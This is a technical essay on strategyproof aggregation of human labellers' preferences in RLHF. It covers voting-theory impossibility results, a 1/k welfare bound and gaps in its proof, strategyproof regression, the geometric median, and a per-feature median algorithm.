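Finite data weaken the incentive to lie but do not remove it. In the eleven-labeller example, the lie puts $b$ ahead by only 0.005 in the summed rewards. If each labeller compares $a$ with $b$ a thousand times, the random error in that sum is about 0.2, roughly forty times the lead, so a choice made from the estimates alone favours $b$ only about half the time. Honest labelling would have put $a$ ahead by 0.89, making $a$ all but certain to be chosen. Labeller 1 therefore still gains from lying, but only about half as much as with unlimited data.

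## Why exact strategyproofness costs welfare

Labellers can manipulate pooling, averaging and max-min, and replacing these with a rule that removes the incentive to lie can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, a strategyproof learner achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, where $k$ is the number of labellers. They reach this bound by extending to RLHF what voting theorists proved about elections in the 1970s.

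### Elections with and without chance

Suppose five people vote on A, B and C. Two rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and the fifth ranks them C, B, A. The option with the most first-place votes wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie with two first-place votes each, so A wins. If the fifth voter pretends to like B best, B wins three to two, and that voter prefers B to A.

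The organisers could prevent this by striking C off the ballot and holding a majority vote between A and B. But then C could not win even if all five people ranked it first. They could also let the first voter decide everything. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that no third kind of repair exists. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, working independently, proved that a rule without chance which picks one winner from ranked ballots has at least one of these properties:

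- One voter, the dictator, always gets their favourite among the possible winners.
- At most two options can ever win.
- Somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting.

Allowing chance makes a few more rules strategyproof. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) gives the example of drawing a ballot at random and choosing its first option. Another example is drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them. Both are strategyproof, and so is tossing a coin to decide which of the two to use. Gibbard proves that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is, like these examples, a lottery over rules that are each either unilateral, meaning only one voter's ballot counts, or a duple, meaning only two fixed options can win.

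A unilateral rule need not be a dictatorship. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) gives the example of tossing a coin between one voter's top two options. That voter has no reason to lie, since any other pair would be worse.

When outcomes are lotteries, a ranking no longer determines what a voter wants. A voter who values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 prefers getting B for certain to a coin toss between A and C, but a voter with the same ranking and values of 10, 1 and 0 prefers the coin toss. Gibbard therefore calls a rule strategyproof only if honesty is best under every set of values that fits the voter's ranking.

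*Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) shows how such rules can reduce welfare. A thousand people choose among 1,001 options. Each has a different favourite, and all of them rank the remaining option second. A rule that picks one person at random and selects their favourite never selects the shared second choice, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their favourite.

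### Turning an election into an RLHF problem

The proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues begins with one prompt and $m$ responses. Each response has its own feature, which is 1 for that response and 0 for the others. A labeller's weight on a feature is then their reward for the corresponding response, so the reward parameters can represent any ranking of the responses.

Each ranking of $m$ responses becomes a list of rewards. The first response gets 1, the second gets $1-\delta$, and the response in place $j > 2$ gets $\delta(m-j)$, where $\delta$ is a small positive number. With five responses and $\delta=0.01$, the rewards are 1, 0.99, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.

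Given these rewards, the learner chooses a response, which we can treat as the winner of an election. A false ballot corresponds to a false reward parameter, so a strategyproof learner makes the election strategyproof. If the learner is deterministic, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem leaves two possibilities.

If the learner can only ever choose between two responses, suppose that all the labellers agree and put two other responses at the top. The best average reward is 1, and the learner achieves at most 0.02. (This step needs at least four responses. The preprint asks for four labellers instead, apparently by mistake.)

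Suppose the learner follows a dictator who ranks $a_1$ first and $a_2$ second, while everyone else ranks $a_2$ first and $a_1$ last. The learner chooses $a_1$, which gives the dictator 1 and everyone else 0. Choosing $a_2$ would have given the dictator 0.99 and everyone else 1.

| Labellers | Average reward from $a_1$ | Average reward from $a_2$ | Loss as $\delta$ approaches 0 | Share of best welfare achieved |
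|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 99/100 | 1/100 |

The loss approaches $(k-1)/k$ (Theorem 3.5), which means the approximation ratio is at most $1/k$ (Corollary 3.6). Collecting more comparisons from each labeller does not help, because the bound holds even when the learner knows the reported rewards exactly. Recruiting more labellers makes the worst case worse, because the dictator is then a smaller fraction of the group.

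A fixed dictator can reduce welfare even further. If the dictator's rewards from $a_1$ and $a_2$ were only 0.02 and 0.01, the learner would still choose $a_1$, and ten labellers would get an average reward of 0.002 instead of about 0.9 from $a_2$.

### Learners whose choice depends on chance

The randomized version matters for RLHF even when the algorithm is deterministic. Honest labels are random under the Bradley-Terry model, so with a finite number of comparisons, a deterministic algorithm still produces a lottery over policies.

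For this case, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a larger version of the shared second choice example. Each of $k$ labellers has a different favourite, and there are $K$ possible compromises. In each version of the problem, all the labellers rank the same compromise second. A dictator never chooses it. A duple can choose at most two of the $K$ compromises, so at least one compromise has at most a $2/K$ probability of winning through duples.

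Take ten labellers and a thousand compromises, and let $\delta$ be close to 0. The neglected compromise would give an average reward of almost 1, but the learner chooses it with a probability of at most 0.002. Every other response pleases at most one labeller and gives an average of about 0.1. The learner's expected welfare is therefore at most about

$$0.002 \times 1 + 0.998 \times 0.1 \approx 0.102 .$$

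As $K$ grows, this approaches $1/k$.

### Gaps in the proof for random learners

The preprint treats every strategyproof rule as a mixture of dictatorships and duples, which leaves out unilateral rules such as tossing a coin between one voter's top two alternatives. In the example with ten labellers, that rule chooses the compromise half the time, and average welfare is about 0.55 instead of 0.1. The example therefore does not establish the claimed loss for this rule.

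In another example, each labeller has two favourites of their own, worth almost the same, and ranks the compromise third. The coin toss never selects the compromise, so average welfare falls back to about 0.1. The example can be adapted in the same way to any strategyproof rule based on rankings. Such a rule cannot make a response less likely to win when a labeller moves it up. Therefore, averaged over all ways of assigning the responses to places in the rankings, a response that everyone puts in place $r$ wins through unilateral rules with probability at most $1/r$. With enough responses and a large enough $r$, the compromise almost never wins.

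The fixed rewards create a harder problem. Gibbard's 1977 theorem requires honesty to be best under every set of values that fits a ranking, but the construction assigns each ranking only one set of rewards. The election therefore inherits strategyproofness only for those rewards. This can matter a great deal when the outcome is random, though it makes no difference otherwise, because a ranking is enough to compare outcomes that are certain.

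Consider an election with ten labellers, 13 responses and $\delta = 0.00001$. With probability 0.99, the rule chooses the response that appears most often among the labellers' top two, with ties broken in a fixed order. Otherwise it draws a labeller and tosses a coin between that labeller's top two. Lying about which responses are in the top two can gain a labeller at most 0.0001 in the first part, because their two favourites are almost equally good and all the others are almost worthless. In the second part the same lie costs about

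$$0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac12 = 0.0005 .$$

Every labeller with these rewards therefore does best by reporting honestly. Yet the rule nearly always selects a shared second choice and achieves more than 99 per cent of the maximum welfare. The rule is not a mixture of unilateral rules and duples, so the step from the learner to Gibbard's theorem does not hold as written.

This is a gap in the proof, but it does not give a counterexample to the theorem, because a strategyproof learner must discourage lies under all reward parameters and this rule does not. For example, a labeller with rewards of 1 and 0.5 for their top two could gain almost 0.5 by hiding their liking for the second, while losing less than 0.001.

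Dutta and colleagues found a related exception. If two voters can value three options only in steps of a quarter, a strategyproof rule can give a 20 per cent chance of winning to a compromise that neither voter ranks first. As the steps become finer, that chance must shrink to zero.

For mechanisms that use chance, the preprint cites a later theorem from Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978). The theorem allows any utilities but assumes that each player has finitely many strategies. A labeller who can report any reward parameter has infinitely many. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that this assumption rules out applying the theorem to direct reports of utilities.

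A 1980 result by Aanund Hylland fills part of the gap. Hylland never published it, but Dutta and colleagues give a proof. If a rule that uses the strength of preferences is strategyproof and always chooses an option that everybody ranks first when there is one, it must pick one person at random, with fixed probabilities, and choose that person's favourite. The shared second choice then produces the full loss. The result does not cover learners that sometimes pass over a unanimous favourite, and such a learner could in principle avoid large losses. In 2013, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen described the general classification of strategyproof rules that use preference strength as an open problem.

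### A direct proof of the ratio

The bound of $1/k$ on the approximation ratio does not need any of these classifications. The proof uses one prompt and $k$ responses, each the favourite of a different labeller. At first, every labeller gets a tiny reward $\eta$ from their own favourite and nothing from the others. The probabilities of the responses add up to 1, so at least one labeller, say labeller 1, has a favourite with probability at most $1/k$.

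Now raise labeller 1's true reward from $\eta$ to 1 and change nothing else. Suppose that honest labelling now made their favourite more likely than before. The original labeller 1 could then have gained by pretending to have a reward of 1. A strategyproof learner must therefore keep the probability at $1/k$ or below, which limits average welfare to

$$W(\hat\pi) \le \frac1k\left(\frac1k + \eta\right).$$

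Always choosing labeller 1's favourite would give an average of $1/k$. The ratio is therefore at most $1/k + \eta$, and $\eta$ can be as small as we like. With ten labellers and $\eta = 0.001$, the learner gets an average of at most 0.0101 when 0.1 is possible.

The proof holds for deterministic and randomized learners and for any number of comparisons. The loss arises because welfare depends on how strongly people care, which they can freely exaggerate. A strategyproof learner therefore cannot give people more of what they want just because they claim to want it more. When rewards are nonnegative, no general argument can lower the bound further, because drawing a labeller at random achieves at least $1/k$ of the best welfare.

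### How to read the bound

The loss is best read as a proportion of the maximum possible welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues define suboptimality as a difference in average reward, but their proof uses this proportion. The two measures agree in their examples, where the best average reward is close to 1, but differ in the direct proof. There, ten labellers lose 90 per cent of the available welfare but only about 0.09 in average reward. A hundred labellers lose 99 per cent of the welfare, which is a difference of about 0.01 in average reward.

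The direct proof therefore establishes Corollary 3.6, but not an absolute loss of $(k-1)/k$ for every learner that uses both randomness and the strength of preferences. For that class, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove a much weaker bound. When each voter's utilities are rescaled so that the best option is worth 1 and the worst 0, no strategyproof rule can guarantee 94 per cent of the maximum welfare.

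Their rescaling also shows how much the bound depends on unequal stakes and long lists of options. With only three options, they find a strategyproof rule that guarantees more than 66 per cent of the best rescaled welfare, even with very many voters. This guarantee doesn't apply to RLHF, because a language model has a vast number of possible responses and the Bradley-Terry model lets one labeller care far more than another.

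All these results concern the worst case. When the labellers agree, even a dictatorship loses nothing.

### Ways round the theorem

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking, but often some rankings make little sense. Suppose five labellers want answers of 100, 150, 200, 400 and 900 words, and each likes an answer less the further its length is from their ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Nobody with single-peaked preferences would like 100 words best, 900 second best and 200 least.

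If the developers choose the mean, the answer has 350 words. The labeller who wants 400 can claim to want 650, which raises the mean to exactly 400. If the developers choose the median, the answer has 200 words, and the same labeller can't gain by lying. Claiming any number above 200 leaves the median where it is, and claiming a number below 200 moves it further from 400. Labellers who want shorter answers can't gain either, because a false claim would leave the median at 200 or raise it. The labeller who wants 200 words already gets that length.

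Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that medians are essentially the only strategyproof rules for this problem that use people's ideal points and treat everyone alike. The developers may add fixed numbers before taking the median. Adding two votes for 300 words, for instance, would move the result from 200 to 300 without giving anybody a reason to lie. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, presents this generalised median as the standard way to avoid the impossibility result when the options lie on a line.

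Whether the median reduces welfare depends on how dissatisfaction grows with distance from a person's ideal. If dissatisfaction is proportional to distance, the median is best, with a total distance of 1,050 words against 1,200 for the mean. If it grows with the square of the distance, the mean is best, and the median produces about 26 per cent more total dissatisfaction.

Developers can also restrict the outcomes. With two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, and the deterministic limit of pooled RLHF that Wojtowicz and colleagues study works similarly, through votes on separate issues. But a majority vote doesn't account for how strongly labellers prefer an option. If three labellers gain 0.1 from one option and two gain 1 from the other, the first option wins and average welfare is 0.34 lower than it would be under the second.

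Payments offer another escape, because they can make an exaggerated claim expensive.

Finally, developers can tolerate a small gain from lying. If they accept gains of up to 0.01, the direct proof no longer works, because a labeller whose favourite is worth only 0.001 can never gain more than 0.001. But tolerance alone is not enough, because a labeller with a reward of 0.5 at stake may still gain much more than 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore combine a small tolerated gain with a restriction on the possible policies, which lets the learner treat each feature separately and take a median.

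## Strategyproof regression as a precedent

Economists and computer scientists had already studied a simpler version of this problem, in which people report numbers instead of choosing between outputs. Each agent $i$ has a publicly known input $x_i$ and a private true value $y_i$. A learner fits a function $f$ to the reported values, and each agent wants the prediction $f(x_i)$ to be as close as possible to $y_i$. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, give the example of the fashion chain Zara, which predicted demand partly from its store managers' requests. Managers earned more when their stores sold more, and they often asked for more than they needed if they suspected a popular item would run short.

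### Why least squares rewards exaggeration

Suppose three agents have true values of 1, 2 and 6, and the learner must fit one constant to all three. Least squares gives the mean, 3, and minimising the sum of absolute errors gives the median, 2. As with the answer lengths earlier, the agent with value 6 can raise the mean to exactly 6 by reporting 15, but cannot raise the median.

The two rules differ in how hard a report pulls on the fitted constant $c$. Under squared error the pull is $2(y_i - c)$, so an agent can pull harder by claiming a more distant value. Under absolute error every report pulls with a force of 1, and only its direction matters, so the agent with value 6 cannot pull $c$ upwards any harder by reporting a higher value.

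Minimising absolute error is also strategyproof for lines. If the same agents are at $x = 0$, 1 and 2, the least squares line predicts 0.5, 3 and 5.5, and the middle agent can lower their prediction from 3 to the true value of 2 by reporting −1. The line with the smallest absolute error passes through the two outer points and predicts 3.5 in the middle, which is worse for the middle agent than the 3 they get from least squares with honest reports. But no report by the middle agent can change it, because missing the middle point always adds half as much error as missing an outer one.

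Dekel and colleagues prove this for any convex class of functions, provided that each agent controls one point and the learner breaks ties in a fixed way. They also show that if a coalition lies and one member gains, another must lose. To see why a single agent cannot gain by lying, suppose the honest fit passes below the agent's true value. Any other report above the fit changes the total error of all nearby functions by the same amount, so the honest fit still has the lowest error among them and, by convexity, overall. The agent can move the fit only by reporting a value below it, which cannot bring the prediction closer to the true value.

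Conversely, they prove that if the slope of the loss grows without limit, as it does for squared error, and the functions cannot fit every possible set of labels exactly, there are true values for which some agent gains by lying.

### Fitting lines with medians

Minimizing absolute error is one of several strategyproof ways to fit a line. Perote and Perote-Pena (2003), in *Strategy-Proof Estimators for Simple Regression*, proposed a family of estimators built from medians. One member is the resistant line, which statisticians already used because outliers barely affect it. It takes a group of agents with small inputs and a group with large inputs, and chooses the line for which the median residual (the reported value minus the prediction) is zero in each group.

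Suppose a coalition of agents lies and the line changes. Two different lines cross at most once, so at least one of the groups is entirely on one side of the crossing. Say the new line is higher for everyone in that group. The group's median residual can be zero again only if someone whose true value was on or below the old line reported a higher value. That person's prediction has moved further from the truth, so the coalition has hurt one of its members.

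Perote and Perote-Pena's estimators use two sets of agents, and whether they are strategyproof depends on how the sets are chosen. In *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) prove that the estimators are group strategyproof if the sets are identical, if a vertical line separates them, or if they are disjoint and one has a single member. Perote and Perote-Pena had claimed that it was enough for the sets to be disjoint or for one to contain the other, but Chen and colleagues found counterexamples to both conditions. In one, an agent at $x=4$ with a true value of 3 gets a prediction of 1 by being honest, but can move it closer to the true value, to 1.8, by reporting 1.8.

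They also extend the resistant line to any number of features, using one group of agents per coefficient. The groups' inputs must be far enough apart that a version of the argument about crossing lines still works. For absolute error, they show that the learner can weight agents differently and add a convex penalty on the fitted function without losing strategyproofness, as long as neither the weights nor the penalty depends on the reports. Some other variations do lose it. For example, taking the 40th percentile of a list of numbers is strategyproof, but the corresponding regression method is not.

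All strategyproof regression rules have one thing in common. If the other agents' reports stay fixed, Chen and colleagues show that agent $i$'s prediction must have the form

$$\hat y_i = \mathrm{median}(y_i, \ell_i, h_i),$$

where the limits $\ell_i$ and $h_i$ depend only on the public inputs and the other reports. An agent who asks for a value between the limits gets it, and an agent who asks for more or less gets the nearer limit.

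### The price in accuracy

A strategyproof fit usually has a larger squared error than least squares would have on honest data. The worst-case ratio of the first error to the second measures the accuracy lost by requiring strategyproofness. Chen and colleagues showed that, for some sets of four or more inputs, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2. Their best guarantee for absolute error was a ratio of $n$, the number of agents.

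Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, close this gap. Let $d$ be the number of coefficients, including the intercept if there is one, and let $\Theta$ be the closed convex set of coefficient vectors that the learner may choose from. The matrix $X$ has one row of inputs per agent, and its columns must be linearly independent. Their rule chooses the vector $\beta$ in $\Theta$ with the smallest weighted total

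$$\sqrt{\tau_1}\,|r_1| + \dots + \sqrt{\tau_n}\,|r_n| ,$$

where $r_i$ is agent $i$'s residual under $\beta$. If several vectors tie, the rule takes the shortest. The leverage score $\tau_i$ measures how strongly the permitted models can move agent $i$'s prediction. If $\Theta$ contains all coefficient vectors, it is the amount by which agent $i$'s least squares prediction rises when they report a value one unit higher.

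Theorem 3.1 states that this rule is well defined and group strategyproof, and that its squared error is at most $k+1$ times the minimum, where $k \le d$ is the affine dimension of $\Theta$. The proof splits the residuals into a part that no permitted model can change and a part that lies in the directions the model can move. The unchangeable part is the same as under least squares. The rest is no longer than the weighted absolute error, which the rule minimises, and because the leverage scores add up to $k$, that error is at most $\sqrt{k}$ times the length of the least squares residual vector $r^*$. With $\hat r$ for the rule's own residuals, this gives

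$$\|\hat r\|^2 \le k\,\|r^*\|^2 + \|r^*\|^2 = (k+1)\,\|r^*\|^2 .$$

An example with twelve agents and the model $y = \beta x$ shows what the weights do. Eleven agents have an input of 1 and a true value of 0, and the twelfth has an input of 10 and a true value of 10. Least squares gives $\beta \approx 0.9$, with a total squared error of 9.9. Minimizing absolute error with equal weights gives $\beta = 0$, where the absolute error is 10, compared with 11 at $\beta = 1$. The squared error at $\beta = 0$ is 100. The leverage weights make the twelfth agent count ten times as much as each of the others, so minimizing the weighted absolute error gives $\beta = 1$, with a squared error of 11.

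If all coefficient vectors are allowed, the bound is $d+1$, and no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee less on every set of inputs. Drawing at random from a fixed list of such rules doesn't help either. Better guarantees are possible if a lie may pay off in some draws as long as it doesn't pay on average, but they depend on how agents feel about errors of different sizes. When agents minimise their expected absolute error, Huang and colleagues find that the best possible ratio is

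$$2 - \frac{1}{\lceil d/2\rceil + 1}.$$

When agents minimise their expected squared error, the best ratio is still $d+1$.

| Coefficients $d$ | Deterministic rule | Random rule, absolute error | Random rule, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/2 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 11/6 | 11 |

When fitting a constant, the random rule for absolute error returns the mean with probability 1/2 and otherwise a randomly chosen agent's report. In the earlier example, the agents' values are 1, 2 and 6. If the third agent reports 15, the mean moves 3 closer to their true value, which lowers their expected error by 1.5. But with probability 1/6 the rule returns 15 instead of 6, which raises their expected error by 9/6, or 1.5, so the agent gains nothing by lying. If the agent wants to minimize squared error instead, a smaller lie helps. Reporting 7 lowers the expected squared error by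 about 0.94 through the mean and raises it by only 0.17 through the random draw.

With more coefficients, the rule selects about $d/2$ agents, fits their reports exactly and uses the remaining degrees of freedom for least squares. Huang and colleagues prove that a random rule can also beat $d+1$ when agents care about any other positive power of the error except the square. All of these random rules require unrestricted coefficients.

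### Agents who give many labels

These guarantees assume that each agent cares about one point, whereas an RLHF labeller judges many pairs. Dekel and colleagues show that minimizing absolute error is no longer strategyproof when agents have several points. Suppose the learner fits a constant to two agents, whose true labels are 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1. Any constant from 0 to 1 has the same total error, and the tie-break selects 0. If the first agent reports 1, 1, 1, the fit becomes 1, and that agent's average error on their true labels falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

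The agent gained by hiding the one label that disagreed with the other two. Dekel and colleagues remove this incentive by having the learner remove such disagreements from every agent's labels. Their method, project-and-fit, finds a best-fitting function for each agent, replaces the agent's labels with that function's values, and then fits one function to all the replaced labels. When the functions are constants, or lines through the origin with one input, the method is group strategyproof and its total absolute error is at most three times the minimum. No strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a lower factor.

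Project-and-fit is not strategyproof for lines with an intercept. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which an agent with two points lowers their average error from 5/8 to 1/2 by lying. They conjecture that, for linear functions of two or more inputs and agents with at least three points each, every strategyproof rule that can return every one of these functions is a dictatorship.

In the most general model, agents care about far more inputs than they label. The learner samples from each agent's inputs and asks them to label the sample. Suppose that, for every function the learner could choose, each agent's average error on their sample is within $\varepsilon/2$ of their average error on all the inputs they care about. A rule that is strategyproof on the sample is then $\varepsilon$-strategyproof overall. The required sample size grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the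 possible gain from lying takes four times as many labels. This is an early example of an incentive guarantee that improves with more data, although the labels contain no noise.

### The geometric median

Labellers' reward parameters are vectors, so a learner that estimates them separately must then combine the vectors. One candidate is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported points. Each report pulls on it with a force of 1, as in the one-dimensional case, and a minority of liars cannot drag it arbitrarily far. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) proves that simple exaggeration doesn't work either, since moving a report straight away from the geometric median does not move the median.

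However, a voter can gain by changing the direction of their pull. Suppose one voter reports (−1, 1.73), another reports a point extremely far to the right, and a third wants (−1, −1.73). If the third voter reports honestly, the geometric median is at about (0, 0), where the three pulls are 120 degrees apart and cancel out. That is a distance of 2 from what the third voter wants. If they report (0, −1.73) instead, the median moves to about (0.5, −0.87), which is 1.73 away.

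El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, measure such gains as ratios. Write $V(s)$ for the outcome when a voter reports $s$, and $t$ for the voter's true target. A rule is $\alpha$-strategyproof if, whatever the others report,

$$\|V(t)-t\| \le (1+\alpha)\,\|V(s)-t\| \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } t.$$

In the example the ratio is 2/1.73, so $\alpha$ would have to be at least 0.15. While $\alpha$ limits the relative gain from lying, the $\varepsilon$ of Kleine Buening and colleagues caps the absolute gain in reward. A lie that cuts the distance from 0.02 to 0.01 requires an $\alpha$ of 1, although the distance falls by only 0.01. A lie that cuts it from 100 to 90 requires an $\alpha$ of only 0.11.

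No finite $\alpha$ works for the geometric median in general. The bad cases arise when the other reports lie almost on a line, as they might on a polarised question. With many voters whose reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, El-Mhamdi and colleagues do obtain a bound. With high probability, $\alpha$ is at most slightly more than

$$\mathrm{SKEW}(H) = \sup_{\|u\|=1} \frac{\|Hu\|}{u^\top H u} - 1 ,$$

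where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average distance to the voters curves around the median. If it curves equally in all directions, the skew is 0 and the incentive to lie vanishes as the number of voters grows. If it curves four times as sharply in one direction as in another, the skew is somewhere between 0.25 and 3.

Strategic voting can make matters worse, because voters gain most by shifting their reports towards the polarised dimension, which flattens the distribution further. Rescaling the space before taking the median can in principle remove the incentive to misreport, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open how to find the right scaling, or whether one always exists. They also cite a 1984 result that, in two dimensions, the only continuous strategyproof rules that treat voters alike take a median of each coordinate separately, possibly with some fixed votes added.

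### From numbers to comparisons

The idea of limiting each person's influence carries over to RLHF, but the theorems don't. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model minimises a logistic loss, whose slope never exceeds 1, so Dekel and colleagues' negative result for steep losses doesn't apply. Labellers can still manipulate pooled RLHF, because each one supplies many labels and can use the comparisons they care little about to influence the ones that matter to them.

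Noise causes another problem. Labellers cannot state their weights directly, so the learner has to estimate them from comparisons, and the estimation error makes an otherwise strategyproof median slightly manipulable. Suppose three labellers judge a single feature, and the policy produces +1 unit of it if their median weight is positive and −1 unit if it is negative. Two of the weights are −1 and 1, and the third labeller's is 0.1. If the learner knew the weights exactly, the third labeller would get +1 by being honest and could not do better. But if the learner estimates the third weight from 400 comparisons between outputs one unit apart, the standard error is about 0.1. The honest estimate is then negative about 16 per cent of the time, and the policy produces −1 unit instead of +1. Labelling as if the weight were 1 practically eliminates that risk and gains the labeller about 0.03 in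 expected reward.

Labellers also care about the policy, not about how well the learner estimates their preferences. For example, a labeller whose true parameter is (1, 0) gets 1/2 from the earlier output $a$, with features (1/2, 1/2), and 3/4 from $b$, with features (3/4, 0). If the learner's combined parameter is (1, 0.6), the policy gives $a$. If it is (3, 0), the policy gives $b$, which the labeller prefers, although (3, 0) is more than three times as far from the labeller's true parameter as (1, 0.6) is. A rule that stops labellers from pulling the estimate closer to their own parameter can therefore still reward lying. Preventing this requires assumptions about which policies are possible, as well as a robust way to combine the parameters.

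## The Pessimistic Median of MLEs algorithm

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm that takes the median of the labellers' weights on each feature. They assume that the possible policies allow the system to raise or lower one feature without affecting the others. If the algorithm had everybody's exact weights, no labeller could gain by lying. But it has to estimate them from noisy comparisons, so labellers keep some incentive to exaggerate.

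### From labels to a policy

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit a separate MLE, $\hat\theta_i$, to each labeller's comparisons.
2. Put a confidence set $C_i = \{\theta : \|\hat\theta_i-\theta\|_{\Sigma_i} \le f\}$ around each estimate.
3. Pick one parameter from each labeller's set and take the median of the $k$ weights on each feature. Doing this for every possible pick gives a set of medians, $\mathcal M = \{\mathrm{med}(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k) : \theta_i\in C_i\}$.
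4. Score each policy by its worst case over that set, $\underline{W}(\pi) = \min_{\theta\in\mathcal M}\langle\theta, z_\pi\rangle$, where $z_\pi$ is the average feature vector of what the policy produces.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

Pessimistic Social Welfare works the same way, except that it averages the parameters in step 3.

With a single feature, each confidence set is an interval. Suppose three labellers have estimated weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, and each interval extends 0.2 to either side. The lower ends are 0.6, 0.1 and −0.7, so the smallest possible median is 0.1. The upper ends are 1.0, 0.5 and −0.3, so the largest possible median is 0.5. If the policy can produce anything from −1 to 1 unit of the feature, the algorithm chooses 1, which scores at least 0.1 for any median in this range.

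If the intervals instead extend 0.4 to either side, the possible medians run from −0.1 to 0.7. Any nonzero amount of the feature, positive or negative, might then do harm, so the algorithm chooses 0.

With several features, each confidence set is an ellipsoid. It is narrow in the directions that a labeller's pairs test well and long in the directions that they test badly. Its half-width along feature $j$ is

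$$f_j = f\sqrt{(\Sigma_i^{-1})_{jj}} .$$

In the earlier example, 99 per cent of the pairs differed only in detail and 1 per cent only in caution. With $f=0.1$, the ellipsoid's half-width is about 0.1 for the weight on detail and 1.0 for the weight on caution. Finding the worst median over many such ellipsoids is a hard optimisation problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues give no procedure for solving it and report no experiments.

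### The hyperrectangle assumption

Assumption 2 in their paper requires the average feature vectors of all possible policies to fill a hyperrectangle, which is a box with any number of dimensions:

$$\{z_\pi : \pi\in\Pi\} = [l_1,u_1]\times\dots\times[l_d,u_d].$$

In the simplest case, every range is $[-1,1]$. If the two features are detail and caution, some policy must then produce answers that are on average as detailed and as cautious as possible. Other policies must achieve the averages at the other three corners of the square $[-1,1]^2$ and at every other point in the square.

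The assumption concerns averages over prompts, so a single prompt need not offer every combination of feature values. Suppose that on half the prompts the policy can choose a detail level of −1 or 1, with caution fixed at 0, and on the other half it can choose a caution level of −1 or 1, with detail fixed at 0. By randomizing separately on each kind of prompt, the policy can set average detail and average caution independently to any values from −1/2 to 1/2. With ten features, this construction would take ten kinds of prompt with two responses each, whereas a single prompt would need a response at each of the 1,024 corners of the box.

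The box makes the choice of policy simple. If the median parameter is $\mu$, the algorithm maximises

$$\langle\mu,z\rangle = \mu_1 z_1+\dots+\mu_d z_d ,$$

and it can maximise each term separately. It sets a feature to the top of its range if the median weight is positive and to the bottom if the weight is negative. Only the signs of the medians matter.

This assumption is how the algorithm avoids the impossibility result. The proof of that result gives every response its own feature, so the average features are the probabilities of the responses and add up to 1. Raising one therefore means lowering another, which the assumption rules out. The assumption also fails when features rise and fall together, as real features such as length and detail often do.

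### Why nobody lies when the weights are known

Suppose three labellers care about two features, and the policy can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Labeller 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Labeller 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | 1/3 | 0 |
| Median | −1 | 1 |

A rule that maximises the average reward sets feature 1 to +1. Labeller 2 wants less of it and can claim a weight of −3. The average weight becomes (3 − 3 − 1)/3 = −1/3, the rule sets the feature to −1, and labeller 2's true reward rises by 2. (The weights on feature 2 cancel out, so the rule is indifferent about it before and after the lie.)

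The median rule sets feature 1 to −1 and feature 2 to +1. Labeller 1 wants to reverse the choice on feature 1, but claiming a weight of 30 or 3,000 leaves the median at −1, and claiming a negative weight would not help either. Labellers 2 and 3 already have what they want on feature 1. Labeller 3 wants to reverse the choice on feature 2 but likewise cannot do so by misreporting. The drawback is that the median does not reflect how much labeller 1 cares about feature 1. Average welfare is −1/3, but it would be 1/3 if feature 1 were set to +1.

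The argument works for any odd number of labellers. Suppose a labeller's true weight on a feature is positive. If the median is positive when they report honestly, the feature is already at the top of its range and they can't do better. If the median is negative, more than half of the weights are negative without counting theirs, so it stays negative whatever they report. The same holds with the signs reversed. Since a labeller's reward is a sum over features, and the policy sets each feature separately, honesty is best overall.

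With known weights, the algorithm amounts to a majority vote on each feature, where each labeller votes for more or less of it. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the same idea to votes on individual queries.

With an even number of labellers, the median is usually the average of the two middle values, which would again let labellers gain by exaggerating. For example, with weights of 1 and −2, the median would be −1/2, and the labeller with weight 1 could raise it to +1/2 by claiming a weight of 3. Always taking the lower of the two middle values avoids this problem.

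### Why noise leaves an incentive

Suppose labellers 2 and 3 have strong, opposite preferences about a feature, so that labeller 1's weight is the median. Labeller 1's true weight is 0.05, and the confidence interval extends 0.1 to either side of the estimate. If the estimate is exactly right, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15. It includes zero, so the algorithm sets the feature to 0 and labeller 1 gets nothing from it.

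Labeller 1 does want more of the feature, but can instead exaggerate how much it matters by labelling as if the weight were 0.5. When the compared outputs differ by one unit of the feature, labeller 1 then chooses the output with more of it 62 per cent of the time instead of 51 per cent. The interval now runs from about 0.4 to 0.6, so the algorithm sets the feature to 1 and labeller 1 gains 0.05.

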